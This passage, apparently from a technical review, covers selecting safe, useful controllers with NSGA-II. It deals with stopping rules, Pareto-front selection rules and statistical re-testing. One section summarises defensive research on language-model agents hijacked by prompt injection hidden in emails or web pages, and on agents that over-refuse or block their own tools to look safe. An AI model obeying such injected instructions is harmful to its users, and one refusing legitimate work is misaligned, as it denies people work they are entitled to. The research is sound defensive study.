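Some stopping rules require several measures to stagnate at once. *Auto-Configured Networks for Multi-Scale Multi-Output Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) tracks the average of each objective on the front, along with the hypervolume, over a window of generations. The search stops only if the relative improvement in all three is below a threshold. For example, with a threshold of 1 per cent, a fall in the average shortfall from 40 to 39.8 would count as stagnation because it is an improvement of only 0.5 per cent, but the search would continue if the hypervolume had risen by 3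 per cent.

Hypervolume also measures how large an improvement is. *Optimising Urban Flood Resilience* (2026) recommends it over counting new solutions on the front, because a search can keep adding solutions that are only slightly better. When each evaluation takes a lot of computation, the study recommends checking for progress over fewer generations, which would also suit CARLA.

A search can use both a computing budget and a convergence test. In *Half a billion simulations* (2015), which calibrated a geographical model, the available computing power determined when the search ended. The hypervolume had levelled off after 120,000 hours of processor time, so the researchers concluded that a longer search with the same method was unlikely to find better results.

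Convergence tests are harder to apply to controllers because the scores are noisy. Kitamura and Tanabe's test problems are formulas that always give the same score for the same solution. In Flappy Ball, new physics in each generation can change the hypervolume even if the population stays the same. Scoring the front on a fixed set of episodes would make the test more reliable but would require extra simulation.

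A search can stagnate without finding a good enough controller, for example when the population contains only parked and reckless cars. A designer could use a threshold on both safety and performance to end a successful search, a convergence test to detect a stuck one, and a budget to limit total computation.

### Stopping early to avoid overfitting

To avoid overfitting, Tutum and colleagues chose their thresholds after some experimentation. An overfitted controller relies on details of its training conditions and does badly when they change. The physics in Flappy Ball varied by up to 20 per cent during training and 75 per cent in the later tests. Once a controller passes 22 pipes without a collision, further evolution may improve its training scores in ways that don't help under the new physics.

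Convergence tests can make this problem worse because they let the search continue as long as training scores improve. A joint threshold can stop the search earlier. However, Tutum and colleagues don't report how their controllers would have performed after shorter or longer searches, so the benefit of their thresholds is unclear.

Networks that met the thresholds didn't all generalize equally well. Tutum and colleagues also evolved an enlarged version of their simplest design, with as many weights as their largest network. It met the same stopping criterion but did worse under new physics than the smaller version, apparently because it overfitted more easily.

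A more direct check is to test the population from time to time on a separate set of physics values that never affects selection, and to stop when the results start to get worse. Testing all 96 Flappy Ball controllers on 20 episodes with these values every 50 generations would add about 2 per cent to the simulation time. Because the designer uses these results to decide when to stop, the final test needs another set of values.

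### Performance floors for language-model agents

Researchers used similar performance floors in 2026 for language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. An agent can avoid nearly all unsafe actions by refusing requests or blocking its own tools, much as a driving controller can avoid leaving its lane by keeping the car parked.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, evolved harnesses, the programs that control what a model reads, which tools it can use and how its actions are checked. Their aim was to stop attackers from taking control of an agent through instructions hidden in emails or web pages. They compared the result with existing defences, some of which stopped every attack but left the agent almost unable to work. These are some of the results with the model GPT-4o-mini:

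| Harness or defence | Ordinary tasks completed (of 60) | Tasks completed under attack (of 560) | Successful attacks (of 560) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 27 | 202 | 282 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MELON | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| AgentWatcher | 23 | 53 | 0 |
| Repeat User Prompt | 25 | 211 | 177 |
| Evolved harness | 28 | 219 | 17 |

Like controller A, CaMeL had perfect safety but completed no tasks. To exclude such solutions, Wang and colleagues required each new harness to keep at least 80 per cent of the initial harness's successes on every measure of usefulness. This meant completing at least 22 of the 60 ordinary tasks and 162 of the 560 tasks under attack. A floor on ordinary tasks alone would have let AgentWatcher through, because it would meet the first requirement but not the second.

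The search applies the floor before choosing parents from the Pareto front. A harness that fails to meet it can't become a parent, but its record stays available to the language models that propose later changes. In one search, 128 attempts produced 33 harnesses that met the requirements.

Wang and colleagues always measure the 80 per cent floor against the initial harness. If each harness only had to keep 80 per cent of its parent's successes, three generations could reduce performance to 51 per cent of the original. They also run the less demanding usefulness tests first and skip the full security evaluation for candidates that fail. A program that evolves controllers could save simulation time in a similar way, for example by skipping the last ten CARLA episodes if a car didn't move in the first two.

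Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, applied a floor to training examples instead of whole agents. When an agent fails a task, the same model proposes eight corrected versions of what it did. Automated checks score each version from 0 to 1 for security, usefulness, avoidance of unnecessary refusals and valid use of tools. A filter removes versions that score too low on any measure except security, including those that refuse a legitimate task. The method then finds the Pareto front of the remaining versions and chooses training examples from it.

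The minimum usefulness score is 0.70 for ordinary tasks, 0.60 for legitimate tasks under attack and 0.20 for harmful requests, where refusal is usually correct. A performance floor for controllers might need similar exceptions, because a car should stop if the road ahead is blocked.

Yin and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a final stage that rewarded only safety. Attacks on this model succeeded 55 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the full method, but it completed only 29 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 39 per cent. Training for safety alone therefore made the agent less useful without making it safer. None of their comparisons removes only the filter, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to the filter.

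*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) sets a hard limit on safety instead. Its agent closes harmless security alerts and sends possible threats to human analysts. An agent that sent every alert to analysts would never miss a threat but would save no work. REFINE therefore looks for the most accurate set of written instructions among those with which the agent catches every threat in 100 past alerts.

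REFINE also applies the limit during the search. It revises the instructions on one batch of alerts at a time, and only tests a revision on all 100 alerts if it misses no threat in its batch. Promising revisions can stay in the search even if they miss a few threats in the full set, but the final instructions must miss none. Chen and colleagues argue that penalties and constrained domination work poorly here because a single edit to the instructions can suddenly change how many threats the agent catches. If no candidate meets the limit, the agent deliberately does nothing, which is safe because all alerts go to human analysts instead.

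The final instructions caught every threat in the past alerts for all four alert types. On later alerts, they caught every threat for three types but only 81 per cent for the fourth.

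## How one controller is chosen from the front

The search produces a front of controllers, but the designer usually needs only one. Tutum and colleagues chose from the networks that met the stopping thresholds in two games, taking the one that passed the most pipes in Flappy Ball and the one that landed in the shortest time in LunarLander. In CARLA, they chose the network closest to the origin, where the safety penalty and the distance from the target are both zero.

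The two rules disagree about the example controllers. If a penalty of up to 15 counts as safe enough, A, B and C qualify, and C wins because its shortfall of 45 is the lowest of the three. The distance from the origin is

distance = √(penalty² + shortfall²)

which comes to 60.2 for B, 47.4 for C, 36.1 for D and 60.2 for E. D wins, although its penalty is twice C's.

Taking the best performer within a limit makes sense if the designer knows the limit and sees no value in being safer than the limit requires. On a front, safer controllers are always worse at the task, so this rule returns the least safe controller that still qualifies. A small error in measuring C's penalty could therefore mean that the chosen controller is over the limit. The distance rule has no limit, so a CARLA network could be closest to the origin and still miss one of the stopping thresholds.

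### How the scale changes the nearest controller

Distance from the origin depends on the units. If every point of penalty in the example counted double, C would be at 54.1 and D at 63.2, so C would win. A common remedy is to rescale each objective so that the lowest score on the front becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The result then depends on which controllers are on the front.

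| Controller | Original scores | Rescaled over A to E | Rescaled over B to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (stands still) | 100 | 1.00 | removed |
| B | 60.2 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| C | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| D | 36.1 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| E | 60.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing A from the front changes the nearest controller from C to D. A widens the shortfall range from 55 points to 95, which makes C's shortfall smaller relative to the range. The choice among the other controllers can therefore depend on one that nobody would use.

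The problem is worse in CARLA, where the two scores differ greatly in size. A car exactly at the stopping thresholds has a penalty of 2,043 and is 55 metres from its target. Its distance from the origin is 2,043.7, so the 55 metres add only 0.7. A car parked 0.1 metres from the lane centre, with a penalty of 60, would be nearer to the origin if its target was less than about 2,000 metres away. Every target was presumably closer than that, because a car would have to average 360 kilometres an hour to cover 2,000 metres in a 20-second episode.

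Tutum and colleagues don't report whether they rescaled the scores. If they didn't, the rule almost amounted to choosing the lowest safety penalty, and only a minimum performance requirement could have prevented it from selecting a car that didn't move. If they rescaled by the front of each run, the relative weight of safety and performance depended on the most extreme cars in that run. With only one run per network design, they may have chosen the three final networks on three different scales, so part of any difference between the designs could come from the selection.

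Recording the penalty as an average per time step would reverse the imbalance. The car at the thresholds would score 3.4 and 55, for a distance of 55.1, and safety would hardly affect the result. A designer can avoid both extremes by fixing the scale in advance, for example by dividing each score by its threshold. The car at the thresholds then scores 1 and 1, for a distance of 1.41, while a car parked 200 metres from its target gets a distance of 3.64.

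### Knee points

A knee point is a place on the front where a small improvement in one objective costs a lot in the other. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) describes a geometric way to find it. The method rescales both objectives, draws a straight line between the two ends of the front, and takes the solution farthest from that line. With p for the rescaled penalty and s for the rescaled shortfall, a controller's distance from the line is

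distance = (1 − p − s) / √2

This gives 0.239 for B, 0.233 for C and 0.242 for D, so D is the knee by a narrow margin. The formula depends only on p + s, so it is a weighted sum whose weights are set by the ends of the front. C lies in a dent in the front, so it can't be selected at any scale.

*Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) defines a knee by its trade-offs. Each solution is scored by the most that one objective could gain per unit that another loses. The knee is the solution with the smallest such ratio, so even the best move away from it gains relatively little for what it loses. On the rescaled example, moving from C to B improves the penalty by 0.167 and worsens the shortfall by 0.158, a ratio of 1.06. Moving from A to B has a ratio of 5.05. The best move from B has a ratio of 1.01 and the best move from D has a ratio of 0.99, so D is again the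 knee.

Finding a knee point requires no information from the designer, but choosing a controller this way assumes that the shape of the front is a good guide to what the designer wants. Neither calculation includes a safety limit. If a regulation caps the penalty at 20, D is unacceptable no matter how sharp the knee is.

### Reference points and TOPSIS

With a reference point, the designer names a target for each objective, and the rule looks for the controller that comes closest to meeting both. One common version gives each controller the larger of two numbers and chooses the controller with the lowest result:

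max[ (penalty − target penalty) / penalty range, (shortfall − target shortfall) / shortfall range ]

Suppose the targets are a penalty of 10 and a shortfall of 40. C misses them by 5/60 = 0.083 and 5/95 = 0.053, so its result is the larger of the two, 0.083. B's result is 0.21 and D's is 0.33, so C is chosen. With targets of 20 and 20, D would be chosen. The formula also works when the targets are too easy, because a controller that beats both gets a negative result. The designer must be able to name sensible targets, and the ranges still affect the answer.

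TOPSIS, short for Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, compares each controller with an imaginary best one and an imaginary worst one.

1. Divide each score by the square root of the sum of all the squared scores on that objective.
2. Multiply by a weight for each objective.
3. Combine the best scores on the front into an ideal point and the worst into an anti-ideal point.
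4. Measure each controller's distance to the ideal (d⁺) and to the anti-ideal (d⁻).
5. Choose the controller with the highest closeness, d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻).

With equal weights, TOPSIS closeness is 0.67 for C, 0.66 for B, 0.63 for D, 0.54 for A and 0.46 for E, so C wins. A does nothing, but it ranks above E because its penalty is so far from the worst. If the designer deletes A and repeats the calculation, D wins with 0.62 and C drops to 0.56. TOPSIS assumes that the weights are right and that being far from the worst scores is valuable in itself.

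### Choice by a person

A designer can also choose a controller by inspecting the front. *Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility* (2020) warns that too many alternatives make such decisions worse, and recommends showing people only a few knee points. This matters with NSGA-II because it can return a front of 96 controllers.

A practical order is to discard every controller that violates a hard limit, keep a handful spread along the rest of the front, and compare neighbours by how much one objective worsens as the other improves. The designer can also watch recordings of each controller for behaviour that neither score measures, such as driving close to other cars.

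This method assumes that people can judge the trade-offs consistently, and two people may choose differently. Writing down the limits before looking at the scores makes it harder to relax those limits for a controller that performs very well.

### Ranking by weights and by thresholds

Researchers who compare training methods face a similar choice. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on industrial planning problems, such as running power stations and managing stock, and scored each algorithm separately on reward and constraint violations.

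Their ranking first keeps only the algorithms on the Pareto front. It then rescales reward (R) and violation (C) to between 0 and 1 and calculates

S = αR − (1 − α)C

for 101 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. The algorithm that wins for the most values of α counts as the best performer. On the example front, with performance in place of reward, B wins for 33 values, D for 26, E for 24 and A for 17, with one tie. B would therefore rank first.

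This avoids choosing a single weight but treats every weight as equally plausible. Half of the values put more weight on reward than on safety, which many designers would never do. Ramanujam and colleagues also note that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favour high-reward algorithms. If the worst algorithm has a violation of 10,000, two others with violations of 10 and 30 differ by only 0.002 after rescaling.

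In a separate check, an algorithm solved a problem to "reasonable optimality" if both its reward was within 35 per cent of the best possible and its violation was below 25. The best possible reward came from a conventional optimisation program, which usually isn't available for evolved controllers.

The two methods gave noticeably different results. The SACPID algorithm was on the Pareto front for three problems but met the violation limit on only one. On three problems no algorithm met both thresholds, but the ranking by weights still put one first. Being on the front, or even ranking first, therefore doesn't show that a controller is good enough to use.

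The selection rules give three different answers on the example:

| Rule | Designer supplies | Choice from A to E | Choice from B to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer within a limit | penalty limit of 15 | C | C |
| Nearest to the origin, rescaled | nothing | C | D |
| Knee, farthest from the line | nothing | D | D |
| Reference point | targets of 10 and 40 | C | C |
| TOPSIS | equal weights | C | D |
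| Best for most weights | nothing | B | B |

The three rules that need no input from the designer choose C, D and B from the full front. Each rule has a built-in trade-off between safety and performance, so the designer should check that this trade-off is acceptable. A stated limit is easier to defend, as long as the measured penalties are accurate.

### Lucky scores

A controller can get through 20 episodes without crashing by luck. If each of the 96 Flappy Ball controllers had a 10 per cent chance of crashing in any episode, each would have a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of completing all 20 without a crash, so about 12 would do so.

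The proportion of risky controllers also matters. Suppose that 90 of the 96 crash in 10 per cent of episodes and the other six in 1 per cent. On average, about 11 of the riskier controllers and five of the safer ones would have clean records, so more than two-thirds of the controllers with clean records would be the riskier kind. Choosing the best performer among them could make a riskier controller even more likely to be selected, because controllers that take risks often do better at the task.

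*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026), a study of simulated warehouse robots, uses a standard formula for what a clean record shows. If a controller has no crashes in n independent episodes, the upper bound on its crash rate is

1 − η^(1/n)

where η is the accepted chance of error. With 20 episodes and η = 0.05, the bound is 0.14. Twenty clean episodes therefore show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the crash rate is below about 14 per cent.

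Even this figure applies only to a controller the designer picked before seeing the results. To cover all 96 controllers at once, the designer can divide the 5 per cent chance of error among them, which raises the bound to about 31 per cent.

The episodes must also be independent. Tutum and colleagues' networks with a memory module keep their memory between episodes while the same physical parameter varies, and reset it only when a different parameter starts to vary. Their 20 Flappy Ball episodes therefore count as four groups of five. If none of the four groups contains a crash, we can conclude only that fewer than about 53 per cent of groups would contain one.

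Statisticians call this problem the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that an optimiser can exploit errors in its predictions, so the chosen policy looks much better than it is. Measurement noise has the same effect. If 96 controllers all had a true shortfall of 50, and each measurement had a standard error of 5, the lowest measured shortfall would be about 38, but re-testing that controller would give about 50.

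Selection can also distort a whole front. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) tuned models that predict whether borrowers will repay, using one set of data to find the front and another to test it. Some models on the front were dominated on the new data. As the search grew from 200 to 500 candidates for one type of model, the front's hypervolume rose from 0.643 to 0.656 on the data used for selection. On the new data, the hypervolume of a pessimistic version of the front, built from the selected models that did worst, fell from 0.606 to 0.572, so a bad choice from the front had worse results after the larger search.

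### Re-testing on fresh episodes

The remedy is to run the promising controllers again on episodes that weren't used to select them. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of learning to balance a pole on a cart, recommends using a small evaluation during training to pick the best few candidates, then a longer evaluation to choose among them.

In the warehouse study, researchers searched for the least communication robots needed to keep the team's success rate within five percentage points of full communication. They used 300, 400 and then 1,000 episodes per candidate in successive stages, with new episodes at each stage, and 3,000 in a final test. They fixed the list of finalists before looking at the final results.

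With eight robots, the setting that the search proposed succeeded in 94.7 per cent of the final episodes, against 99.1 per cent with full communication. The difference of 4.4 points was within the limit, but after allowing for uncertainty it could have been as large as 6.2 points, so the setting failed the test. A setting that sent more messages passed with 96.3 per cent. The first setting may still be adequate, but the 3,000 episodes didn't confirm this.

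Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, give a procedure for choosing from a front with a statistical guarantee. For controllers, it would work like this:

1. Use one set of episodes to find the front, and order its controllers from most to least likely to meet the safety limit.
2. Test them in that order on a second set of episodes, and stop at the first one that fails.
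3. Choose the best performer among those that passed.

Suppose the limit is a crash rate of 5 per cent, and the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance of approving anything worse. A controller tested on 100 fresh episodes passes if it crashes at most once, because a controller with a true crash rate of 5 per cent would have so few crashes only 3.7 per cent of the time. If B has no crashes, C has one and D has four, then B and C pass, testing stops when D fails, and the designer chooses C.

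Stopping at the first failure keeps the overall chance of error at 5 per cent. If the designer tested B, C, D and E in any order and divided the chance of error among them, each would have to pass at 1.25 per cent. C would then fail, because one crash in 100 would be too many. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) explains that testing only the front also helps, because every additional candidate makes the test harder to pass.

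Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried the procedure on language models that save computation by skipping parts of their network. Choosing the setting that used the least computation while appearing to meet an accuracy limit broke that limit more often than the 10 per cent of the time they allowed, while their procedure stayed within that rate. The guarantee is not specific to language models, but it requires independent episodes from the conditions in which the controller will work. If no controller passes, the procedure returns none.

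Fresh episodes from the same simulator can't correct the simulator's own errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) argues similarly that, for predictive models, splitting the data removes bias from random noise but not the model's own bias.

A more accurate simulator can help in choosing a controller from the front. In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) used NSGA-II to evolve neural networks that control the chlorination of drinking water. They scored candidates with a fast neural network that imitates a water simulator, then ran the best trade-offs from the front in the simulator itself. The final evaluation also included infection risk, which they had left out of the search because contamination events occur at random.

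### Dividing the test budget

Re-testing takes few episodes compared with evolution. In Flappy Ball, a designer could run 12 controllers with clean records through 60 new episodes each. A controller that crashes in 10 per cent of episodes has a 0.2 per cent chance of completing all 60 without a crash, while one that crashes in 1 per cent has a 55 per cent chance. Testing the best three survivors for 300 more episodes each would bring the total to 1,620, fewer than the 1,920 episodes in a single generation.

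On a real robot, measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands. With only 20 trials per controller, even an 18-point difference in success rate leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the apparently worse controller is actually better.

*A particle swarm optimization with a reduced-subspace trust-region safeguard* (2026) shows how much testing a careful study may do. It tuned controllers for machines that touch and push objects. Training took 13,616 simulated episodes, and the final tests took 38,400, covering four controllers and eight repetitions of the experiment. The study also kept a fixed controller as a fallback in case the tuned candidate wasn't good enough to adopt.

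A designer doesn't have to give every controller the same number of episodes. Optimal computing budget allocation, a method from the 1990s, gives more to those whose scores are noisy or close to the deciding line. When the question is which controllers meet a limit, each one's share is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation of its score / gap between its average and the limit)²

If the penalty limit is 20 and the scores of B, C and D are equally noisy, their gaps are 15, 5 and 10, so the shares are in the ratio 4 : 36 : 9. Out of 490 episodes, B would get 40, C 360 and D 90.

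This formula can fail badly when crashes are rare. A controller that hasn't crashed yet may have a measured standard deviation of 0, and the formula then gives it no more episodes. Its clean record may be luck, so every finalist needs a minimum number of episodes, whatever the formula assigns.

Testing can also stop early once the answer is clear. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that lets researchers check the results after each trial without raising the chance of a false conclusion, as repeated checks would in an ordinary test. It distinguished between robot controllers sooner when the researchers scored partial progress instead of only success or failure. A Flappy Ball test could compare the number of pipes passed instead of only whether the ball finished the course.

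### Searching for failures

Random episodes are an inefficient way to find rare failures, so a designer can also search for them. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) presents INDAGO-Nexus, which evolves test scenarios for a trained agent. Its two objectives are how likely the agent is to fail and how much the scenario differs from those already selected. NSGA-II is one of the two algorithms it can use.

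Running every candidate scenario would take too long, so a small neural network estimates how likely the agent is to fail in each one. The network learns from records of which starting conditions led to failure during the agent's training. The search begins with scenarios in which the agent failed during training and changes details such as the positions of parked cars. When the hypervolume stops rising, the program saves one scenario from the front and starts again. Finally, it runs the saved scenarios to see which ones actually make the agent fail.

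Bartlett and colleagues compared it with INDAGO, an earlier tool that only looks for likely failures. They grouped similar failures together and counted the groups. These are the medians over 50 runs:

| Agent | Kinds of failure, INDAGO | Kinds of failure, INDAGO-Nexus | Reduction in time to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking car | 5 | 7 | 18% |
| Self-driving car | 3 | 5.5 | 67% |
| Walking humanoid | 1 | 1 | 36% |

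For the parking car, INDAGO found more failures in total (14.5 against 10), but more of them were alike. Varied failures are more useful to a designer because ten versions of the same crash reveal only one weakness. For the humanoid, the second objective didn't increase the number of kinds of failure found.

INDAGO-Nexus also chooses from a front each time it saves a scenario. Bartlett and colleagues compared choosing the knee point with choosing the scenario most likely to cause a failure. With NSGA-II and their better measure of diversity, choosing the knee point found seven kinds of failure in parking, compared with four for the most likely failure. With the self-driving car, it found five, compared with six, but they still recommend the knee point overall.

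This kind of search shows that a controller can fail, but not how often it would fail in normal use, because the scenarios are deliberately difficult, so it complements random re-testing. If a search found that C crashes whenever gravity is weak and the upward flap is strong, the designer could reject C and consider B, or add those conditions to the training episodes and evolve again. Either way, the designer would need random episodes not used for any earlier decision to estimate the new controller's crash rate.

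## What experiments show about controllers evolved this way

After choosing their controllers, Tutum and colleagues tested them under physics far outside the training range to see which of three network designs performed best. They evolved all three with NSGA-II, so the tests don't measure what NSGA-II or the performance floor contributed. A few other experiments come closer to measuring this, two of them with language-model agents.

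### Three network designs under new physics

The full design, called Context+Skill, has three parts. The Skill module responds to the current sensor readings. The Context module is a long short-term memory (LSTM) cell, a small network that stores information from earlier time steps, so it can detect, for example, that the ball is falling more slowly than usual. The Controller combines their outputs and chooses the action. The other two designs are Skill-only, which omits the Context module and so has no memory, and Context-only, which omits the Skill module.

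The idea comes from earlier work on poker, in which one network chose the move and another adjusted it to the opponent's style. After training against a few simple opponents, the two networks together played well against much stronger ones.

The tests changed all the physical parameters at once, not one at a time as in training, and over a much wider range:

| Task | Training range | Test range | Test grid | Episodes per network |
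|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Ball | ±20% | ±75% | 10 values of 4 parameters, 3 episodes each | 30,000 |
| LunarLander | ±10% | ±50% | 20 values of 3 parameters, 3 episodes each | 24,000 |
| CARLA | ±15% | ±35% | 35 values of 2 parameters, 1 episode each | 1,225 |

The CARLA cars also drove on a new track with sharper bends.

Very few of these tests resembled training. In Flappy Ball, only two of the ten gravity values (0.92 and 1.08) lie within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, and each of the other three parameters also has only two values within its training range. All four parameters are within range in only 2⁴ = 16 of the 10,000 combinations, or 48 of the 30,000 episodes.

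Context+Skill did best overall, but its safety results in CARLA were mixed:

| Task | Context+Skill compared with | Safety | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Ball | either smaller design | much better | much better |
| LunarLander | either smaller design | much better | much better |
| CARLA | Skill-only | much closer to the lane centre, about equally wobbly | better |
| CARLA | Context-only | much less wobbly, about as close to the lane centre or slightly farther away | slightly better |

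In LunarLander, a better safety score may reflect lower fuel use as well as fewer crashes.

Tutum and colleagues present these results as histograms of the difference between two networks. They show which network was safer, but not how often the safer one crashed, so a designer can't tell from them whether any of the controllers was safe enough to use.

The Flappy Ball result is the most reliable because it comes from six evolutionary runs per design, and Tutum and Miikkulainen report that these gave similar distributions. LunarLander had five runs per design. CARLA had only one, so its 1,225 test episodes cover a single evolved controller per design, and another run might have produced a better or worse one.

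### The test with 21 pipes

Tutum and colleagues examined one Flappy Ball test in detail. Forward flaps were 75 per cent stronger than usual, while upward flaps, gravity and drag were all about 42 per cent weaker, so the ball sped up easily and fell slowly. The Context-only controller hit six pipes and Skill-only hit five, but Context+Skill passed all 21.

Both smaller networks flapped up and forward after the fourth pipe, rose too high and couldn't descend in time for the fifth. Context+Skill held back before the fifth pipe was visible, which left time for the weak gravity and drag to bring the ball down. Context+Skill never used the upward flap alone in this test.

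The outputs of both modules in the full network changed very little under the new physics, even though one might expect the Context module to signal the new physics with a large change. Tutum and colleagues reduced each module's output to its main components and compared these with the components under normal physics. The mean squared change in the largest Skill component was 0.414 in Skill-only but 0.007 in the full network. For the largest Context component, it was 0.139 in Context-only and 0.004 in the full network.

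The proposed explanation is that the two modules learned to present unfamiliar situations to the Controller as the kind of input it had evolved to handle. This fits the behaviour, but the evidence comes from a single set of physics values.

### One objective or two in robot navigation

Moshaiov and Zadok ran the same NSGA-II program with one objective and with two, so their study bears more directly on whether the second objective helps. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot 5.5 centimetres wide in a maze with 13 targets. The safety score for each time step is

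V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − I)

- V is the robot's speed, from 0 to 1.
- Δv is the difference between the speeds of its two wheels.
- I is the strongest reading from its obstacle sensors, from 0 to 1.

A robot driving straight at full speed in an open area scores 1 for that step. With wheel speeds of 0.5 and 0.25 and an obstacle reading of 0.4, it scores 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.225. The program adds up the scores until the robot hits something or reaches 200 steps, then divides by 200, so an early crash lowers the result.

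A parked robot gets a safety score of 0 because V is 0, so no performance floor is needed to exclude it. However, the formula doesn't stop a robot from avoiding the task. The targets were mostly in narrow passages, and the safest robots spent their time driving around a large empty area instead.

The performance score is also an average over 200 steps. A step that reaches a target earns 50 points, and every other step earns 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the nearest remaining target.

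For the single-objective runs, Moshaiov and Zadok held one of the two scores constant, so NSGA-II ranked controllers only by the other. Every version evolved 56 controllers for 300 generations and was run 30 times, so all versions used about the same amount of computation.

They then placed the best controllers in a different maze with one distant target. These are the results for networks that first sort the sensor readings into types of situation:

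| Objectives during evolution | Controller tested | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | safest | no |
| Targets only | best at reaching targets | yes |
| Both | safest | yes |
| Both | best at reaching targets | yes, by a much shorter but less safe route |

The safest controller from the two-objective search could still find the target, whereas controllers evolved for safety alone could not. This suggests that evolving for safety and performance together gave even the safest controllers on the Pareto front some skill at the task.

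Controllers evolved only to reach targets also succeeded in the new maze, so the two-objective search wasn't necessary. Ordinary feed-forward networks failed whether they were evolved with one objective or two. Moshaiov and Zadok therefore attribute the ability to handle a new maze to the type of network rather than to NSGA-II.

New controllers were also evolved from random weights in the second maze. With two objectives, the median safety score was higher than with safety as the only objective, and more controllers reached the target than with targets as the only objective. This supports the argument that a more varied population can help a search find better solutions even on a single score. However, the results appear only in graphs, without a significance test for this comparison, and no run used a weighted sum of the two scores.

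The runs also varied a lot. The median hypervolume was 1.55, and the middle half of the runs ranged from 0.95 to 1.7. No run found the entire best front assembled from all 30 runs. If CARLA runs vary as much, one run per design is a weak basis for comparing designs.

### Switching between reactor controllers

Kotecha, Bloor and colleagues (2025), in *MORL4PC*, used NSGA-II to evolve neural networks that control a chemical reactor. Each network reads the concentration of an ingredient and the reactor's temperature, then sets the temperature of the cooling water. One objective is the squared difference between the actual and desired concentration. The other is the operating cost, which at each step is

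α × (cooling temperature − reactor temperature)² + β × (1 if an emergency shutdown occurs, otherwise 0)

Safety affects the cost only through the shutdown term, so β hides a trade-off inside one objective, as the steering factor does in CARLA. Suppose an episode has 200 steps and a shutdown adds 50 to the cost. A controller with a heat cost of 1 per step and one shutdown has a total cost of 250, the same as a controller with a heat cost of 1.25 per step and no shutdown. NSGA-II would not distinguish between them on this objective.

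The experiment simulated fouling, a build-up of material that makes cooling less effective over time. Kotecha and colleagues compared one fixed controller with a strategy that switched between controllers on the front as conditions changed. Switching reduced the concentration error significantly but made little difference to cost.

Keeping the whole front after the search is practical because an operator can change controllers without evolving new ones. The study does not show that NSGA-II found better controllers than another method would have, since it has no baseline trained on a single combined reward. Its results are graphs for one simulated reactor, and they do not show safety separately from cost.

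### Non-dominated sorting inside a planner

*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether sorting by dominance helps when safety and reward conflict. The method learns a model of the system from experience. Before each real action, it tries out 100 small neural networks in the model over the next ten steps. It then picks the network with the lowest predicted safety cost, using reward to break ties, and applies that network's first action.

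Two versions of the planner search with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best network found in each cell. Safe MAP-Elites breeds only from networks with no predicted safety cost, and adds random networks if there are too few of these. Pareto Safe MAP-Elites sorts all the stored networks into fronts, as NSGA-II does, and breeds from the best front first. It doesn't use crowding distance or the rest of NSGA-II.

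The tests used two simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the controller had to swing a pendulum upright without passing through a forbidden range of angles. In Acrobot, it had to raise the tip of a double pendulum as high as possible, but any height above 3 was unsafe. Higher rewards are better in both tasks, even when they are negative.

| Method | Pendulum reward | Pendulum, time unsafe | Acrobot reward | Acrobot, time unsafe |
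|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto Safe MAP-Elites | −2.27 | 0.58% | 1.65 | 1.42% |
| Safe MAP-Elites | −2.20 | 0.63% | 1.64 | 1.10% |
| Safe random search | −2.09 | 0.35% | 1.35 | 1.10% |
| MAP-Elites without safety | −2.53 | 3.01% | 2.12 | 25.6% |
| CPO | −6.06 | 1.73% | 0.94 | 5.43% |
| PPO with Lagrangian limit | −4.10 | 2.05% | 0.94 | 3.70% |
| TRPO with Lagrangian limit | −7.02 | 1.31% | 1.02 | 4.20% |

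Sorting into fronts had no clear advantage over breeding only from safe networks. The two versions had almost the same rewards, and the uncertainty ranges for their safety results overlapped widely.

All three safe planners beat the constrained reinforcement learning methods at the bottom of the table. But so did random search, which uses neither evolution nor fronts, so the advantage probably comes from planning with a learned model. The planners also needed at most a tenth as many steps on the real system, though they simulated about 1,000 steps in the model for each real one.

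Safety and performance didn't always conflict. In Pendulum, the planners that considered safety also got higher rewards than plain MAP-Elites. Paolo and colleagues suggest that the forbidden angles steered the search towards the better side of the swing.

### Evolution combined with reinforcement learning

Hybrid methods use reinforcement learning to improve an evolving population. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Gavra and van Kampen (2024) present SERL, a hybrid that combines a genetic algorithm with the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3 to fly a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. SERL doesn't use NSGA-II or search for a Pareto front.

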